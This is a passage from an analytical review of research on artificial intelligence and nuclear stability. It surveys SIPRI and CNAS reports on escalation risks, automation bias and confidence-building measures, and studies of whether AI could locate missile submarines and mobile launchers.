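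A state with enough money and skill might join a capability race. SIPRI preferred this term to "arms race" because countries were competing more for researchers, data and computing power than for large numbers of weapons. Most nuclear powers had published AI strategies with competitive ambitions, but none clearly linked AI to nuclear deterrence. The main danger, as in RAND's Air Force study, is that competing states will keep lowering their safety standards.

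A state that cannot keep up might strengthen its nuclear arsenal instead. In 2014 the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead militarily through technologies such as AI. According to one study the report cites, Russia intended to respond by relying on nuclear weapons, as the United States had done in the 1950s to make up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces.

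Nuclear doctrine might change too. China and India both promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and workshop participants discussed whether either might abandon that promise if it feared losing its ability to retaliate.

A frightened state might also raise the alert level of its weapons. In 2020 only Russia and the United States kept nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. If other states did the same, leaders would have less time to think in a crisis. Some participants doubted that worry about AI alone would lead a state to do this.

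Finally, an insecure government might automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimetr. Boulanin and colleagues considered full automation unlikely among the major powers, but no agreement prohibited it. In August 2019, two American experts had publicly called for an American version based on machine learning.

Some of these reactions may not be destabilizing. A country that responds to a rival's AI by making its missiles harder to destroy is strengthening its arsenal, which is on the list of dangerous reactions, but it is also acquiring more survivable delivery systems, which the report counts as stabilizing. A large force of vulnerable missiles would be much worse for stability than a small force of well-hidden ones.

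### Three ways a crisis could turn nuclear

The workshops also considered how AI might lead to the actual use of nuclear weapons. Their scenarios cover accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation.

In the accidental scenario, a warning system based on machine learning wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to respond, much as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Some participants expected automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, because operators would know that the new system usually outperformed the old one. Others worried that people who only supervise a complex system lose track of what it is doing and cannot take over in time. According to the report, this problem led to two friendly-fire incidents involving the American Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003.

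A Russian expert replied that false alarms happen all the time and that nuclear powers check them against several independent systems. How much this helps depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. If two systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will raise one on the same day about once in a million days. If half of each system's false alarms come from a shared weakness, this will happen about once in 2,000 days. Systems trained on similar simulations of a nuclear attack could easily share a weakness.

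The main inadvertent scenario begins near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base. Russian sensors detect an unknown underwater object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and aviation forces on high alert, the United States notices and does the same, and the crisis grows. The object is a surveillance drone that an American ally has lost control of, and the ally hasn't told Washington. The scenario doesn't fit neatly into one category, because an accident starts the crisis and misinterpretation makes it worse.

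Participants did not think that mistaking a drone's purpose would alone cause a nuclear war, at least in the near term. China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it about a week later, with little damage to relations. Seizing a crewed submarine would have been far more serious. India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory in February 2019, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons. A Pakistani participant nevertheless thought that Pakistan was more likely than India to escalate inadvertently, because India has stronger conventional forces and a no-first-use policy.

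In another inadvertent scenario, a third party fakes evidence, such as convincing videos of American soldiers killed by chemical weapons in Syria or of American nuclear forces going on high alert. Participants thought governments would eventually expose such fakes, but perhaps only after serious tension. They also believed few groups had the expertise to make them. That obstacle has mostly disappeared since 2020, because ordinary users can now generate realistic video and speech from a short written request.

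In one of the two deliberate scenarios, a government strikes first because an AI system predicts that an enemy is preparing an attack. Participants doubted that anyone could build a reliable system like this without real attacks to train it on, or that a government would act on its prediction alone. They found the other scenario more believable. In it, a country that is hopelessly outmatched in conventional war, partly because of its enemy's AI, turns to nuclear weapons to compensate. The two countries would already have to be in a deep crisis or at war.

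### AI in nuclear forces around 2020

The report includes a table for each of the eight declared nuclear powers showing where AI was in use or under development in systems relevant to nuclear deterrence. The tables cover early warning, command, weapon delivery and supporting activities such as cyber defense.

Eleven of the 13 entries for the United States were still in research and development. They included Project Maven, which analyzed drone video, and Deep Green, a program to help commanders compare possible courses of action. Only the Aegis missile defense system was deployed. Five of Russia's eight entries were deployed, but Boulanin and colleagues judged the United States to be the most advanced in military AI.

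The explanation is that the tables counted more than AI in use in nuclear forces. One of Russia's deployed systems was Perimetr, which dates from 1985 and follows a few fixed rules. Several British entries were conventional weapons or commercial products with no role in Britain's nuclear force, which is entirely submarine-based. Many Chinese and Indian entries were guesses about where AI might be useful, and the evidence for North Korea came largely from university papers on subjects such as mobile robots and detecting network intrusions.

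The tables are more useful as a record of interest than as a measure of progress. They contain no clear case of machine learning controlling a nuclear launch. The American and Russian technology in service relied mainly on older, hand-written programs, and Boulanin and colleagues described it as brittle.

### What SIPRI recommended

Boulanin and colleagues recommended four kinds of action: building a shared understanding of the risks, being more open about military AI, working together on safety problems, and agreeing on limits. They suggested holding talks among researchers first and among officials later. Governments could also publish their military AI policies, name a contact for questions about them, and announce exercises that others might misread.

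SIPRI advised states to keep warning systems separate from launch systems, with people as the only link between them. It recommended that warning systems use different types of sensors and algorithms trained on different data, and that human analysts check the results. It also advised states to keep machine learning out of nuclear command until someone finds a reliable way to test it.

Some of their strongest proposals had little to do with AI. They wanted every nuclear power to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia and the United States to take their weapons off high alert. Both steps would make a false warning less dangerous, whatever its source. But some participants, notably Russians and Americans, disagreed about no first use, and the authors considered both steps unrealistic at the time.

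Workshop participants generally thought it was too early for a treaty on AI and nuclear weapons. The most promising limit was a ban on fully automated nuclear command, because full automation made everyone uncomfortable. Inspectors would have to read the code of a rival's command system to verify such a ban, and no nuclear power is likely to allow that. SIPRI suggested that states could agree to the ban without verification, as they did with biological weapons in 1972. This might strengthen a norm against full automation, but a government that secretly feared a decapitating strike could still break the ban.

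### Why there was no overall verdict

SIPRI's press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* (2020), was worded more confidently than the report. Boulanin and colleagues had concluded that it was too early to determine AI's net effect because governments had revealed little about their plans, the technology was immature, and the effects would vary by region. They also thought that political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much as AI in any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the press release, Topychkanov warned against both overestimating the danger and doing nothing.

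This caution was reasonable, but it makes the scheme hard to test. Almost every entry describes something AI "could" do, with no probability attached, so nearly any outcome would be consistent with it. Counting the entries also doesn't show whether AI is stabilizing on balance. There are five stabilizing uses and four destabilizing ones, but a single serious threat to submarines could far outweigh better simulations and maintenance.

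The scheme works best for a specific system with a known owner, target and rival, such as Chinese sensors at a chokepoint that Indian submarines must use. The scheme is much harder to apply to AI in general, which Boulanin and colleagues compared to electricity.

The most important omission from both lists is software that advises commanders, although the American, Chinese and Indian tables all include examples. Boulanin and colleagues did not expect machine learning to transform nuclear command soon, partly because its results were too unpredictable. SIPRI gave this use more attention only in its papers of 2024 and 2025. General-purpose models have made the gap more serious because the same model can examine satellite images, look for flaws in software, play a wargame and recommend a response to an attack. Its place on the lists would therefore change with the task.

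## 2019 to 2023: CNAS on accidents, speed and unintended war

SIPRI's lists group AI by military use, while writers at or close to CNAS, the Washington institute, started from what might go wrong. A machine might fail, its operators might trust it too much, or it might work as intended but too fast for anyone to stop it. These problems can arise in a drone, a warning system or software that advises a commander.

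Horowitz did much of this work with Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz, Scharre and the defense analyst Alexander Velez-Green wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a December 2019 paper that they had discussed in draft almost two years earlier. They used "autonomous systems" mostly to mean older software that follows if-then rules. They considered machine learning too unreliable for nuclear operations and expected cautious governments to agree.

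### Trusting machines too little or too much

Keeping a person in charge helps little if that person misjudges the machine. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe two such errors, trusting the machine too little and trusting it too much. In one set of experiments, people who saw mistakes lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was better overall. In flight simulators, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems that it failed to flag and trusted it over their own training. Human operators had the final say in the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question."

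The paper's most relevant historical case is VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB built to determine when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit data that fit their leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made its numbers more persuasive. In 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an attack. Soviet leaders were already afraid, so it is hard to tell how much difference the program made.

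Newer software might not do much better, because a country preparing to strike first may look just like one preparing to retaliate against an expected attack. A good peacetime record is weak evidence that a system can detect a real attack, since a program that reported "no attack" every day would have been right every day so far. Leaders might still come to rely on a system with such a record. Horowitz has since suggested, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that the risks may change as people gain experience with AI.

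Some remedies are simple. In the 1983 false alarm, Petrov's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike" when the satellite had detected only a flash of light. A screen that displayed "flash" would have made it clearer that someone still had to interpret the signal, although that takes time. Governments also have to choose between more false alarms and more missed attacks. A state with vulnerable weapons has more reason to want a sensitive alarm than one whose weapons would survive a first strike, which can tolerate a missed warning. The paper reports that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm.

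A state could also try to make a nuclear threat more credible by automating it, for example by announcing that any attack on its air defenses would automatically trigger a nuclear launch. Horowitz and his co-authors doubted that this would work. A rival cannot see what software will do, so the state would lose the ability to change its mind and still not frighten anyone. Horowitz now seems to take the idea more seriously. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

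### Uncrewed nuclear weapons and conventional war

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, like SIPRI, weighed the endurance of uncrewed aircraft against the risk of losing control of a nuclear-armed drone. The longest missions by crews of the American B-2 bomber have lasted about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, which recovered its technology. A similar accident with a nuclear-armed drone would be far worse. A third party might also take control of a drone and use it to start a war between two other countries.

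Horowitz and his co-authors thought that Russia's Status-6 torpedo would add little to deterrence, because it can reach only ships and coastal targets. They worried more about how slow it is, because Russia and the United States might agree to stop fighting while it was still on its way and hard to recall. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea.

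The paper expressed doubt that AI would soon let a country find and destroy all of a rival's hidden nuclear forces. It gave more weight to a danger also raised in the RAND and SIPRI studies, that a country losing a conventional war to autonomous weapons might turn to nuclear ones. But much of the technology is commercial and spreads easily, so it could help weaker countries catch up and rely less on nuclear weapons.

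Automation can give leaders more time to decide if only one side has it, and less if both do. Suppose an attack takes 30 minutes to arrive and a government needs 20 minutes to process the warning and send orders, which leaves its leaders 10 minutes to decide. If automation cuts the 20 minutes to five, they have 25 minutes to decide. But if the rival's automation then cuts the attack time to 10 minutes, they have five, half of what they had before either side automated.

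The authors left open whether AI would strengthen or weaken nuclear stability overall, but they considered the potential risks large. Later writers have cited the paper on both sides of the argument. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), for example, cites it for both the benefits of AI in early warning and the shortage of data to train such systems.

### Machine-speed combat

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Scharre and Horowitz widened the subject from nuclear weapons to unintended war in general. The report, which draws on workshops in 2019 and 2020, divides most of the risks into two groups. The first comes from the limits of the technology and how militaries use it, since an unreliable or poorly understood system could cause an accident almost anywhere. The second comes from particular missions, such as nuclear operations, where AI might be dangerous even if it worked correctly.

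The groups overlap, because the report discusses early warning as a risky mission but lists unreliable algorithms and people who trust them too much among its dangers. The division is still useful because the two kinds of risk call for different remedies. Better testing can make a system more reliable, but if the mission itself is the problem, a government may have to keep AI out of it.

Scharre and Horowitz discuss a danger that requires no malfunction, which Chinese writers had called the battlefield "singularity" and Americans "hyperwar." As both sides' weapons react faster, waiting for a human to approve each action becomes a serious handicap. Commanders then hand more decisions to machines, even if they would rather not, because they expect to lose otherwise. A mistake that would once have caused a local skirmish could now set off a series of reactions before anyone had time to intervene.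 Leaders might also find it harder to end the war.

Commercial software has already interacted in ways its users did not intend. In one of the report's examples, two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a book about flies above $23 million on Amazon. One program set its price just below the competitor's, and the competitor's program set its own about 27 percent above the first, so each round raised both prices by roughly a quarter. Neither seller wanted this, though both programs worked as written. Stock markets have had similar accidents.

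The comparison with financial markets supports only part of the argument. Prices can change instantly, but ships, troops and ammunition take time to move, which gives people some chance to step in. Machine-speed escalation is most plausible in cyberattacks, missile defense and encounters between drones already close together. Scharre and Horowitz had no example from a real war. The nearest evidence is RAND's 2020 wargame, in which autonomous systems escalated in ways that players could not manage.

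### The race to cut testing

Scharre and Horowitz considered talk of an AI arms race overblown because military spending on AI was still modest and armed forces were adopting AI, a general-purpose technology like the computer, much as they had adopted earlier information technology. They worried instead about a "race to the bottom" on safety, a risk that RAND's Air Force study also identified, driven by each country's suspicion that others will field AI first. They suggested that competition may have hurried the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines and ballistic missiles that did not mature until after the war.

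Reassurance can stop such a race only if countries prefer to test when they believe their rivals are testing too. Suppose that fielding an undertested system does a country 20 units of expected harm through accidents, and that falling behind a rival that rushes does 50. If getting ahead of a careful rival brings a benefit of 10, the country does better by rushing only when it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to rush. Convincing evidence of the rival's testing could then persuade it to wait. If getting ahead brings a benefit of 30, the country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, and reassurance won't change its choice. The gain from being first is probably largest just before or during a war, which is also when, according to the report, the pressure to skip tests will be greatest.

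The report's description of gradual adoption now looks dated. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, describes the US Department of War as moving aggressively to field AI and cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war. Fast adoption does not prove that anyone has cut testing, but it suggests that the pressure to do so has grown.

### What a commander meant

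Rival forces often meet in places like the South China Sea, where each side wants to look firm without starting a fight. A human officer can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," but Scharre and Horowitz argued that even the most advanced AI of the time could not. An autonomous ship would follow its programming even if a change in the situation made its rules foolish. Because no programmer can foresee every situation, a government that sends such a ship into a crisis has in effect made some of its decisions in advance.

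The claim that AI cannot understand broad guidance is now outdated. It relied on a 2020 critique of GPT-3, an early language model, and current models can easily explain what that instruction means and why its two halves might conflict. But a machine that understands an order may not carry it out sensibly when its sensors are unreliable and an enemy is trying to fool it, and many military drones run on much simpler software than these models.

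The report raises two other concerns about autonomous systems in a crisis, which depend less on how intelligent the systems are. First, if a drone fires on a patrol boat, the other government has to guess whether a leader ordered the attack or the drone did something its owners didn't intend. Second, if a drone is out of radio contact, its owners cannot call it back after a ceasefire. Human forces can also fight on because they are out of contact. In the War of 1812, American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had agreed on peace, because the news had not reached them.

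### Five pathways to conflict with China

Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, applied this approach to a single rivalry in CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023). They wrote about "strategic risks," meaning a higher risk of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war, and avoided the term "strategic stability" because it has so many definitions. They identified five pathways by which military AI could raise those risks. The explanations and examples in this table are based on Stokes's testimony to a congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), which explained how the pathways might work.

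| Pathway | How it could raise the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Many small improvements add up and tip the balance toward China | More efficient maintenance and logistics, or drones that fly alongside crewed fighters |
| Decisions and information | Leaders have less time, worse information or an opponent trying to mislead them | A large disinformation campaign during a crisis |
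| Autonomous uncrewed systems | Leaders take more risks when no crew is in danger, or a machine malfunctions | One side sends a drone on a mission that the other considers a provocation |
| Intelligence and surveillance | New ways of watching appear where countries have few agreed rules | Surveillance balloons |
| Command, control and communications | AI helps each side disrupt the other's command links | Leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces use them early |

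The list covers much more than nuclear weapons. It includes better logistics because a China that could do more with the same budget might be more willing to fight. Stokes thought this shift in the overall balance was perhaps the most likely source of risk, but also the hardest to measure or to attribute to AI alone. He expected most changes in the near and medium term to be small. He considered using AI to track missiles and submarines still theoretical, but thought it might become feasible in the medium term.

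In the first pathway, the report treats only a Chinese advantage as a risk, and it advises Washington to stay at the cutting edge and constrain China's progress. Beijing could make the same argument about an American advantage. Stokes acknowledged that Chinese experts fear American AI could expose their nuclear forces, and that this may be one of several reasons China is expanding its arsenal. Some of the competition CNAS recommended could therefore increase the risks it wanted to reduce. The report also called for negotiations with China on confidence-building measures, and its 2025 successor added Russia to the analysis.

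### Confidence-building measures and their drawbacks

Confidence-building measures are steps, such as advance notification, hotlines or shared rules, that lower the risk of unintended war, usually without limiting weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous maneuvers by their warships. Scharre and Horowitz modeled their most developed proposal, an international autonomous incidents agreement, on the 1972 agreement.

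Such an agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces. One possible rule is that an autonomous system never fires first. Governments could also notify each other before sending autonomous systems into disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. They could see whether a ship or aircraft obeyed the rules, so they would not need to inspect each other's software.

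The authors conceded that countries may break rules when the advantage is large enough. Before the First World War, naval law restricted attacks on merchant ships, but submarines could not comply without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare. American and Chinese forces have continued to have dangerous encounters despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. A rule against firing first could also fail if a sensor error caused one machine to detect a false attack and fire, because the other would then be free to shoot back.

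Agreements can limit the damage even when they fail to prevent a clash. When Chinese and Indian troops fought on their disputed border in 2020, both sides generally avoided firearms, as earlier agreements required, which probably kept the death toll down.

Direct talks between militaries would let one side ask what the other side's drone was doing, or why the other side was investing in nuclear automation. Scharre and Horowitz admitted that such talks are hardest to hold when distrust is greatest and the need is most urgent. Countries could also paint or electronically mark their autonomous systems, but a rival might suspect deception or misunderstand the marking. Keeping such systems out of a disputed area might look like giving up a territorial claim.

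Sharing methods for testing AI has a different drawback. Better tests would make a rival's weapons less prone to accidents but also more effective in war. The authors suggested sharing only general information about procedures and left each government to judge whether reliable or unreliable weapons in a rival's hands were the greater threat.

For nuclear forces, Scharre and Horowitz proposed that every nuclear power promise to keep humans in control of all launch decisions. They conceded that this would also mean giving up the assurance of retaliation that Perimetr was meant to provide. A government could cheat, as with the ban that SIPRI suggested, but they thought cheating would do other countries little harm, since most would sign only if they already planned to keep humans in control.

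They also proposed a ban on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other recoverable platforms that carry nuclear weapons. They knew of no country that had deployed one, which might make agreement easier. Russian officers, however, had discussed an uncrewed nuclear bomber. The ban would not cover one-way missiles, bombs or torpedoes, so as written it would exempt Status-6, the weapon that had caused much of the concern.

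### Applying the measures to foundation models

*U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (March 2023), a CNAS commentary, treated Microsoft and Google's hasty release of chatbots as a warning to militaries about unproven technology. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab then held a workshop on foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. Participants came from companies including Anthropic and Microsoft, and from universities and institutes such as CNAS.

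*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) presents the resulting proposals. Some were familiar, such as crisis hotlines, sharing reports of incidents and joint exercises. Others came from the AI industry. Developers could publish descriptions of what a model can do and how it might fail, mark AI-generated content so that others can trace it, and share the data and tests they use to evaluate models. Experts from different organizations could also work together to find a model's weaknesses.

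The workshop favored voluntary measures because they are easy to change. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a detailed treaty could soon be out of date. United Nations talks on conventional weapons also tend to leave out general-purpose models, which are not obviously weapons. Private companies build most of these models, so they could carry out some of the measures without waiting for governments. A hotline would still need officials at both ends, however, because a company can't speak for a state in a military crisis.

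Shoker and colleagues were more optimistic than CNAS about sharing safety work. They argued that safety research is largely separate from performance research, so companies could publish their safety research and keep their performance research private. This is plausible for work that teaches a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but much less so for a military targeting system, where the tests that make a weapon safer may also make it more accurate.

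## Whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles, 2018 to 2026

Nearly every framework treats tracking missile submarines and mobile launchers as destabilizing, because it threatens second-strike capability. Experts disagree about whether tracking will work. Participants in RAND's San Francisco workshop were split, Boulanin and colleagues noted naval specialists' doubts about the open ocean, and Stokes thought tracking might become feasible in the medium term.

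These studies covered many applications and gave little space to the engineering. Specialists examined it more closely in a set of articles in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2024 and 2025. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) assessed satellites, missiles and machine learning, and *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) examined American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines.

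### The chain from detection to strike

To disarm a rival, an attacker must detect each launcher and missile submarine, identify it, track it as it moves, pass its position to a weapon, and destroy it before that position is out of date. The attacker must also strike all the targets at nearly the same time, since any that survive can retaliate.

The chances of success multiply along the chain. If each of the five steps works 95 percent of the time and the failures are unrelated, the whole chain works only about 77 percent of the time. For the chain to work 95 percent of the time, each step has to work about 99 percent of the time.

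AI helps most with identification and tracking. Satellites, drones and sonar arrays collect far more data than people can examine, and machine learning can pick out likely targets and combine reports from different sensors. It can also suggest where to search. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that tried to train software to outperform people at tracking. AI helps less with detection, because software can recover only limited information from a signal fainter than the surrounding noise. It also cannot make existing missiles fly faster.

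### Road-mobile launchers

Satellite cameras take sharp pictures, but they pose a limited threat to launchers because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30 percent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran found from a year of weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time. An attacker therefore needs radar to watch a large country continuously.

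Tracking mobile missiles with radar satellites used to be too expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could produce detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites at roughly $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, and Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. This is probably the best technical reason to think that mobile missiles are becoming easier to find. But the saving is smaller than the prices imply, because a small satellite costs 100 to 200 times less than a large one but surveys about 100 times less area per orbit.

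The attacker then has to recognize the launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary semi-truck, one of hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. If 100 such launchers were hidden among 300,000 trucks, software that recognized 99 percent of the launchers and mistook only 1 percent of the trucks for launchers would flag 99 launchers and 3,000 trucks.

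The software's estimates of its own reliability may also be wrong. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognize a missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was correct about 25 percent of the time but reported a 90 percent success rate. Fetter and Sankaran also describe experiments in which researchers fooled an image classifier without knowing how it worked. They built a substitute, found images that fooled it, and showed that the same images fooled the original.

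Much of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier. Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 warning that the cost of computing would soon hold back deep learning, which has not happened. Better models should make fewer accidental errors like the Air Force program's, but they help less with a truck that looks the same from above as every other truck.

### The cost of delay

A correctly identified launcher can still drive away before a weapon arrives. Suppose an attacker fires at a launcher's last known position, and the launcher drives off at 40 kilometers per hour in an unknown direction. When the weapon arrives, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the delay. The table compares that circle's area with the 28 square kilometers that a weapon with a lethal radius of 3 kilometers would destroy.

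| Delay | Distance the launcher can travel | Area where it could be | Ratio to the area destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 square km | 1.2 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 square km | 4.9 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 square km | 44 |

The ratio grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter. After 30 minutes, the attacker would need more than 50 warheads to cover the whole circle, because round blast areas must overlap to leave no gaps. If the launcher had to stay on a single straight road, seven warheads would cover the 40-kilometer stretch where it could be. Fetter and Sankaran give similar figures of several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen for one that can use other roads or drive across country.

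AI can shorten the time it takes to find a launcher and report its position, but most of the delay before a strike is flight time. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles would need hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. An attacker could send new positions to a missile in flight, but the United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot maneuver after the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch. To reduce the delay to five minutes, an attacker would need weapons based close to the launchers, which would create the danger to crisis stability that Geist and Lohn described.

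Mobile missile launchers may be most vulnerable before they leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an attacker that cannot track launchers once they disperse might still see preparations to move them, and might strike while it knows where they are. Watching a few known bases for unusual activity is much easier for AI than searching a whole country. A state could reduce this danger by always keeping some launchers away from their bases.

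### Missile submarines

Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so submarine hunters rely mainly on sound. Stefanick notes that the range of passive sonar, which only listens, seems to be shrinking despite better software, because submarines have become so quiet. They occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. Active sonar sends out pulses and listens for echoes. It can find a quiet submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away and avoid them.

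False alarms limit how much software can help find submarines. Searching a large area of ocean can mean deciding millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. A system that made a million such decisions an hour and mistook noise for a submarine once in a million times would raise about 24 false alarms a day. A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. Tracking software joins separate detections into a path, and false detections can form paths that look like real ones. Stefanick explains that such software can fail above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power.

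Searching for a moving target is also slow. In a simple model with a perfect sensor of fixed range, let T be the time needed to sweep an area once. A stationary submarine is certain to turn up in that time, but a moving one can slip into water that the hunter has already searched. The chance of finding it by time t is about

1 − e^(−t/T).

If one sweep takes 10 days, the hunter has a 63 percent chance of finding a submarine after 10 days, 95 percent after 30 and 99 percent after 46. American missile submarines can operate in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, so even one sweep would be extremely difficult.

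A hunter can avoid this search by waiting outside a port and following a submarine as it leaves. American attack submarines did this to Soviet ones during the Cold War. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." But passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so the hunter has to maneuver to work out the distance, which requires it to be quieter and faster than its target. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Underwater drones usually lack the endurance to follow a submarine for long, and drones that work in groups have to communicate, which can give them away.

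Satellites are unlikely to find submarines. A submarine moving fast near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimeters high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine traveling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters makes no detectable waves.

### Chokepoints and protected waters

Boulanin and colleagues considered detection at chokepoints a more realistic danger to submarines than detection in the open ocean. One chokepoint is the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Another, for Chinese submarines, is the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide passage between Japanese islands on the way to the open Pacific. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of how well American sensors would work there. It estimated that long arrays on the seabed could detect a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometers away,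 depending on the conditions and the method of analysis, and a fast one from 50 to 90 kilometers away. A single line across the strait might therefore need between two and 25 arrays to detect slow submarines.

A detection at a chokepoint also loses its value quickly, because a submarine moving at only 5 knots could be 1,500 kilometers away within a week. Unless something follows each submarine, the attacker knows how many are at sea but not where they are.

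Russia and China can avoid chokepoints by keeping their missile submarines close to home, in waters protected by aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. An American attack submarine that enters these waters can itself be detected while it searches. Suppose that, in any given hour, the defender is three times as likely to detect the attack submarine as the attack submarine is to detect the missile submarine. The defender then has a 75 percent chance of detecting the other side first, and can raise that chance by adding sensors. If the attack submarine starts to follow a missile submarine, the missile submarine can lead it past a field of sensors.

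Decoys give the defender another advantage. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised the Surrogat, an underwater drone with a range of about 1,400 kilometers that can imitate a submarine. In shallow water, sounds from far away lose the details that distinguish a real submarine from a recording, and checking with active sonar reveals the hunter. The Surrogat may not work as advertised, but even an imperfect decoy can waste a hunter's time.

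Stefanick concludes that new technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to expose them, and that they should remain reliable for at least 20 years. This conclusion seems well supported for American submarines, but the evidence on Chinese ones is thinner and partly contradictory. The US Office of Naval Intelligence indicated in 2009 that China's Jin class was easier to detect than Russian Akula submarines, while a Chinese source had described it as about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. Stefanick also has to assume that submarines can get safely from port to deep water, because there is little public information about how countries protect them on the way.

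### Why a few survivors matter

A disarming strike can destroy nearly every launcher and still fail. The table shows the chance that none survives, assuming each launcher's survival is independent of the others'.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Force of 10 launchers | Force of 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |

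An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers should expect five to survive. It would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher to have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100.

In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because the attacker would use the same satellites and software against every launcher. In the extreme case, the attacks all succeed or all fail, so the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 5 percent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still five, but destroying every launcher has gone from nearly impossible to likely. A shared weakness in how a country hides its launchers is therefore especially dangerous, and a country can protect itself by using several kinds of launcher and hiding them in several ways.

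Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for SIPRI in 2025, expect large and diverse nuclear forces to remain relatively secure but think that smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. An attacker would still need enough weapons to hit scattered and hardened targets, and some of these countries' rivals don't have enough. A 60 percent chance of destroying all 10 of a country's launchers would leave a 40 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, which few leaders would accept in peacetime. The country with 10 launchers might still find those odds frightening in a crisis and could respond by building more, which may be part of the reason China is doing so.

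### Geist's case for deception

By 2023, several analysts had predicted that AI would expose hidden nuclear forces. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, had warned that widespread sensors and the analysis of very large data sets could make even moving missiles and submarines vulnerable. Edward Geist, who had co-written RAND's 2018 paper, replied in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data would not give an attacker a complete picture of the battlefield.

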